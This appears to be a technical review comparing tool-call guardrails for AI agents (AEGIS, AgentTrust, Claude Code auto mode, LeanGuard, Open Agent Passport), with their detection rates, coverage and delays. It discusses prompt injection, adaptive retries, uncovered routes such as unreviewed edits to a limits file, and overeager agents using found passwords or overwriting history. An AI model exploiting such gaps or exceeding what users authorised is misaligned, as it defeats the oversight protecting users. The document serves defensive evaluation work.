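A developer needs to know both the share of harmful actions a check reads and the share of those it stops, because the product of the two is the share of all harmful actions stopped. Suppose a check reads 60% of an agent's harmful actions and stops 95% of those. Out of 100 harmful actions, 40 never reach the check and it approves 3, so it stops 57% (0.60 × 0.95). A test that included only the calls it reads would report 95%.

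With these invented numbers, perfect accuracy would raise the total only to 60%, while extending coverage to 90% would raise it to 85.5% if the check were equally accurate on the new routes. An attacker who knows which routes are uncovered will choose those, so coverage during an attack can be much lower than during ordinary work.

### Fixed rules that read only the call

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a check at the earliest point a developer can reach with a commercial API. Their software patches the provider's client library. When a response contains a tool call, the software sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service and suspends the agent until the service responds. The service extracts all text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, and applies the company's policies, but it doesn't read the conversation.

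AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common way of tampering with a query.

The 48 attacks came from known techniques, mostly of the same kinds that the patterns cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, catching all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. A call to pay 1,200 for invoice A-17 contains no suspicious text, so only a company policy with a payment limit could stop it.

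In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) built a larger set of 170 rules and compared it with other methods. AgentTrust runs inside the agent's process and receives each proposed action just before execution, as a record of the tool, its parameters and the raw command or address. Before applying the rules, it rewrites shell commands into plainer forms, because the shell lets people split up or encode a program's name. On 630 scenarios, removing this step raised the share of dangerous calls it let through from 6.4% to 15.7%.

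### Rules against a model's judgment

Yang ran several methods on those 630 scenarios, of which 344 were dangerous and 188 safe. The rest deserved only a warning.

| Method | Dangerous calls let through | Safe calls flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2.04 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, as judge | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1,271 ms |
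| AgentTrust's rules, then DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, a chatbot safety tool, using DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 98.4% | 4,315 ms |

Yang's table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that AgentTrust does best on every measure. The model judge let through about a quarter as many dangerous calls as the rules did. The rules were much faster, flagged slightly fewer safe calls, and agreed more often with the allow, warn and block labels.

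The rules also had an advantage in this test. Whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test, while DeepSeek-V3 received only a short prompt and no such corrections. On an earlier set of 300 scenarios, adding 46 rules to a version with 22 raised accuracy from 44.3% to 94.0%, though part of that gain may come from fitting the rules to the test. Yang also wrote the labels, and a second person might have classified some commands differently.

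Combining the two methods missed the fewest attacks of any usable option. The combination blocks any call the rules block, sends the rest to the model, and takes the stricter answer. Its median delay of 8.6 milliseconds understates the delay in ordinary work. More than half of the test calls were dangerous, and the rules blocked most of those at once, but calls that went to the model waited about 1.6 seconds on average. Nearly all calls in ordinary work are harmless, so nearly all would go to the model.

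Many of the model's false alarms came from missing context. It flagged routine commands such as copying files to a staging server, because nothing in the call showed that the company considered that server safe.

AgentTrust can also track a session and look for sequences of calls that are dangerous only in combination, much as two payments of 60 can get around a limit of 100. Switching this feature off changed none of the accuracy results because every scenario contained only one call, so the test doesn't show whether the feature works.

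### Adding the conversation

A check needs to see the employee's request to catch a payment that matches the ledger but that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviews an action just before it executes. The classifier receives the user's messages, including the request, and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tool results. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

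| Test | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send out private data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, and Anthropic reports the same result in its post on containment as roughly 83% caught. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

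In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A classifier could similarly take "sort out the supplier's invoices" as permission to make a payment.

Anthropic also varied the classifier's input. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when the input included Claude's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and that the agent's own account of its actions influences the verdict. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic compromised by giving it the user messages and the tool calls.

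Leaving out tool results also protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But it also prevents the classifier from tracing a value to its source. If the agent read the amount on invoice A-17 from a file, the classifier has no way to check whether the file contained 120 or 1,200.

Auto mode also leaves some actions unchecked by design. To save time, edits inside the project folder normally skip the classifier, so an agent could raise the payment limit without a review if `limits.py` is in that folder.

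In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) added three checks to the LlamaIndex framework, just before each step that executes tools. The checks receive the whole conversation, the list of available tools and the proposed calls. They look for bad arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If a check finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and up to two more tries before the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

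An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 originally failed 151 of 580 office and customer-service scenarios. With the checks, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%) but failed 2 of the 429 in which it had originally succeeded (0.5%). Across six models, the checks raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points and did worse than the checks for every model.

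These figures mainly measure whether the agent did its job correctly, so they can't be compared with AEGIS's 48 blocked attacks. About a third of the scenarios included a disturbance, such as an error message, missing data or an injected instruction, and the recovery rate combines all of these with ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decisions in the checks, although Naik and colleagues call the checks rule-based. The same model helped write the scenarios and scored the results, so its weaknesses could affect the decisions, the scenarios and the scores. Its scores matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

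Their results don't contradict Anthropic's finding about longer records, because the two checks require different information. Checking whether an argument is correct often requires an earlier tool's result, such as the amount on an invoice, while checking whether the user gave permission mostly requires the user's own words.

### Adding the backend's records

A check that reads the backend can compare a call with facts that neither the model nor an attacker wrote. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places such a check between the model's structured call and the tool. The check takes a snapshot of the backend's data, keeps a journal of earlier actions, and does not treat tool output as evidence. A supplier's email that claims "the manager has approved this" would therefore have no effect on the check.

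People write the policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The check allows a call only if all of these hold:

- at least one rule permits it
- every requirement that applies to it is met
- no prohibition applies
- the check could evaluate all the relevant rules without an error

For `pay_invoice`, the requirements could be that the ledger lists the invoice as open, the amounts match, and a manager has confirmed this exact payment. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always agree with the formal meaning of the policy. The proof doesn't establish that the policy is right or that the snapshot is accurate.

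The first test of LeanGuard used five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. In 1,390 unguarded runs, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed data. With LeanGuard there were none, but that follows from its design, which executes only what the policy allows.

The effect on ordinary work is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without explanation. When LeanGuard also returned the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and chance could explain the drop from 72.7%. The explanation also made agents less likely to repeat a refused call, reducing the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719.

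A language model that judged the runs against the original written policies still found breaches in 6.5% of the runs with explanations, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, because it had no access to the backend facts that LeanGuard had used. Others were breaches of written rules that nobody had translated into Lean.

The second test, DTap, contains prompt-injection attacks. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, which arrive through material the agent reads, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because Sankar and colleagues had allowed the agents to read records but not change them. The policy therefore blocked legitimate bookings and emails along with the attacks. In the telecom tasks, which seldom require a change, legitimate work was unaffected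 and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false statement about a bill. Catching it would require a check on the final reply, such as AgentDoG.

Sankar and colleagues also ran two other guards on τ²-bench. Agents broke LeanGuard's policy in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model, and in 2.6% with Progent, which uses symbolic rules. Without a guard, the rate was 2.0%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Scoring the guards by LeanGuard's own rules favours LeanGuard. Most of the remaining breaches involved the current state of a record or a missing earlier step, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer.

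### Attackers who can try again

In nearly all these tests the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else.

The exception is the live test of the Open Agent Passport. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes this specification, in which a hook compares each call with a signed record of what the agent may do, including limits per payment and per day. In Claude Code, it uses the `PreToolUse` hook. The check reads the call, the agent's record and the policy, and doesn't use a language model to decide. If it can't reach its policy, it refuses the call.

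Uchibeke offered a $5,000 prize to anyone who could get an unauthorised action past the system. Under a permissive policy, people talked the model into the action 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and the prize went unclaimed.

That is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't help when a fixed rule makes the decision. It isn't evidence about where to put the check, because Uchibeke changed the policy and left the hook where it was. The zero alone also doesn't show that the policy was good, because it leaves out legitimate payments that the policy would refuse.

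Repeated attempts matter more when a check relies on a model. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, injected instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could produce a rise of that size, because 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time.

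The same arithmetic applies to auto mode. If each new version of an attack had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one got past would be 16% with three versions and 69% with twenty. Auto mode limits retries by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that catches one version will often catch similar ones, which lowers the attacker's odds, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than these figures.

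### Delay and wrongly blocked calls

The published delays differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Check | How it decides | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | Fixed rules in the agent's process | About 2 ms |
| AEGIS | Fixed rules in a separate local service | 8.3 ms |
| Open Agent Passport | Fixed rules and a signed record | 53 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Yang's test | Language model over a network | About 1,300 ms |

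The slowest 1% of AEGIS's decisions took at least 23.1 milliseconds. Each team used its own equipment, so the small differences between the rule-based checks mean little, but the gap between rule-based and model-based checks is real. A delay of 1.3 seconds hardly matters before a payment, but it adds more than two minutes to a task with 100 calls.

Anthropic doesn't report auto mode's delay in milliseconds, and the main text of *Guardian Agent Bench* doesn't report one for its three checks, which run in parallel but each call a model. LeanGuard's advertised 2 milliseconds is the time for an offline search for a corrected version of a refused call. Sankar and colleagues don't report how long the check itself takes, including the time to read the backend.

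Wrongly blocked calls can be a bigger problem for users than the delay, because harmless calls are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. At auto mode's measured rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of the harmful calls and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls. At AEGIS's rate of 1.2%, about 120 harmless calls would be blocked.

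Auto mode is designed to limit the disruption from such mistakes. When it refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so the user may never have to step in. A check that ended the task after each refusal would need a much lower error rate.

Whether these errors are acceptable depends on the alternative. In its first post, Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement over running with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the change for most plans in August, Anthropic claims that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own tests. Both can be true because users who face dozens of prompts rarely review them carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better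 than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have failed to prevent 11% of the actions.

### Nobody has varied only the placement

Developers produced the main results for their own systems in the cases of AEGIS, AgentTrust, LeanGuard, the Open Agent Passport and auto mode, and Naik and colleagues tested their own guardrails on their own benchmark. Anthropic has since commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code, and Willison notes that this work covers prompt injection. Independent tests of the other systems would be valuable, particularly with attacks their developers haven't seen.

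The scores also don't show which interception point is better. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks by reading the model's response, and auto mode caught 83% of overeager actions just before execution, but their tests, rules and available information all differed.

None of these studies holds one policy fixed while changing where it is enforced. *APort Vault* (2026), the follow-up to Uchibeke's paper, comes closest. It takes attacks written by people competing for a bounty, replays them against 14 models from 8 laboratories under different enforcement architectures, and counts the actions that executed. But two architectures can differ in more than the position of the check, and a replayed attack can't adapt to a new defence. The ActPlane study gave every system the same 38 rules, but the kernel monitor differed from the model and the text patterns it was compared with in how it made decisions as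 well as where it ran. Guardscope compared placements, but only by coverage.

A direct test could enforce one rule, such as "pay only the amount in the ledger", with the same code in a hook, at a gateway and in the handler. Researchers would give each copy the same ledger access and test it with the same mixture of tool calls, scripts and forged requests. They would count the wrong payments that reached the bank and the correct ones that didn't.
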